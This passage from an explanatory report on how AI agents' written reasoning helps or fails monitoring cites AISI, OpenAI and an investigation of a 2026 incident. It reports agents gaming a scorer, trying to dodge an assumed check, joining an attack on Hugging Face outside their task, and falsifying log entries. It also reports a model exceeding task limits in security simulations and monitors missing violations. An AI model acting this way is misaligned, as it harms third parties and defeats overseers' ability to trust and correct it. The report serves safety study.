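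Like OpenAI, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found a decline. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI reported that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening, based on tests of models before their release.

One of AISI's results suggests that seeing an agent's reasoning can make a monitor miss more violations. According to Exame, AISI had a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, look for violations by GPT-6 Astra in a security simulation. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. In its report on the newer model, OpenAI did not say how many records AISI compared or why the monitor did worse, and AISI notes that related models may share blind spots. The reasoning may have made the violations sound justified. The people who checked Magentic-UI's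 answers also tended to accept a wrong answer when the process behind it seemed reasonable.

### Harder tasks and less familiar ones

A difficult task forces the model to write more, which should make its written reasoning more complete but may also make it harder to follow. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, training for correct answers alone reduced people's accuracy most on the problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, which are the ones where checking matters most. But the reasoning of the models that Emmons and colleagues tested remained readable on difficult benchmarks. The effect of difficulty on readability therefore seems to depend on how developers trained the model.

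None of these studies varied how familiar a task was while keeping its difficulty the same, so they don't show whether reasoning becomes less readable or faithful in unfamiliar situations. OpenAI's comparison of large and small models measured ability on maths, science and coding, and OpenAI warns that the tradeoff could change for tasks unlike those in training.

An unfamiliar situation can also be easy. A capable model may decide what to do with a parcel in one step and write no reasoning, even though this is when the nurse would most want an explanation. As models learn to do more without writing, a larger share of their surprising decisions could have no written reasoning.

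The results also don't show how well a human supervisor could tell from the written reasoning why an agent acted. The monitors in OpenAI's and AISI's tests were language models. Kirchner and colleagues tested people, but their contractors judged maths solutions rather than an agent's motives. A supervisor also needs access to the reasoning, which developers don't always provide. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, compared Astra with GPT-5.5 instead of GPT-5.6 Sol because it couldn't see Sol's reasoning.

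### Reading the reasoning after an incident

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a set of cybersecurity problems that each agent was meant to work on alone. About 700 of them instead took part in a joint attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

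Judging by their written reasoning, many agents had concluded that their problem was impossible and wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could get a passing score anyway. Someone who had only a list of their actions might have assumed that they were looking for the answers. The agents also believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, and they made elaborate efforts to get round this check, but OpenAI didn't use one. A supervisor could hardly have inferred this false belief from their actions.

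The reasoning also showed that the agents knew the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group's efforts and because they were generally inclined to help other agents.

The source of that inclination is less clear. An OpenAI researcher said that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, and they may have treated messages from other agents as instructions. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training. They also couldn't question the model behind about 95% of the agents, so they couldn't test whether it would have acted differently without its stated reasons.

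The volume of text limited what Wijk and colleagues could check. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and short passages were hard to interpret without a lot of context. In six days at OpenAI, the investigators spent about $400,000 in computing credits on agents that read the transcripts and wrote over a thousand pages of analysis. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

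The record of actions was not fully reliable either. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some entries, though only in small and obvious tests. They showed little interest in altering their reasoning, and one wondered whether its thoughts were logged. They may have been open about cheating partly because they didn't expect anyone to read their reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* lists as an open question whether models' reasoning becomes less informative when they know someone is monitoring it.

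According to OpenAI, AISI had similar difficulty determining motive when it tested Astra on simulated security problems. In runs that AISI selected as more likely to lead to violations, Astra's reasoning always considered what the task allowed, but Astra often went beyond it anyway. It also frequently wrote that the environment might be simulated. If Astra broke the rules only because it thought nothing was real, the tests are weaker evidence of what it would do in a real network. AISI could see this suspicion in the reasoning but could not tell how much it had influenced Astra's actions, so it began further experiments to find out.
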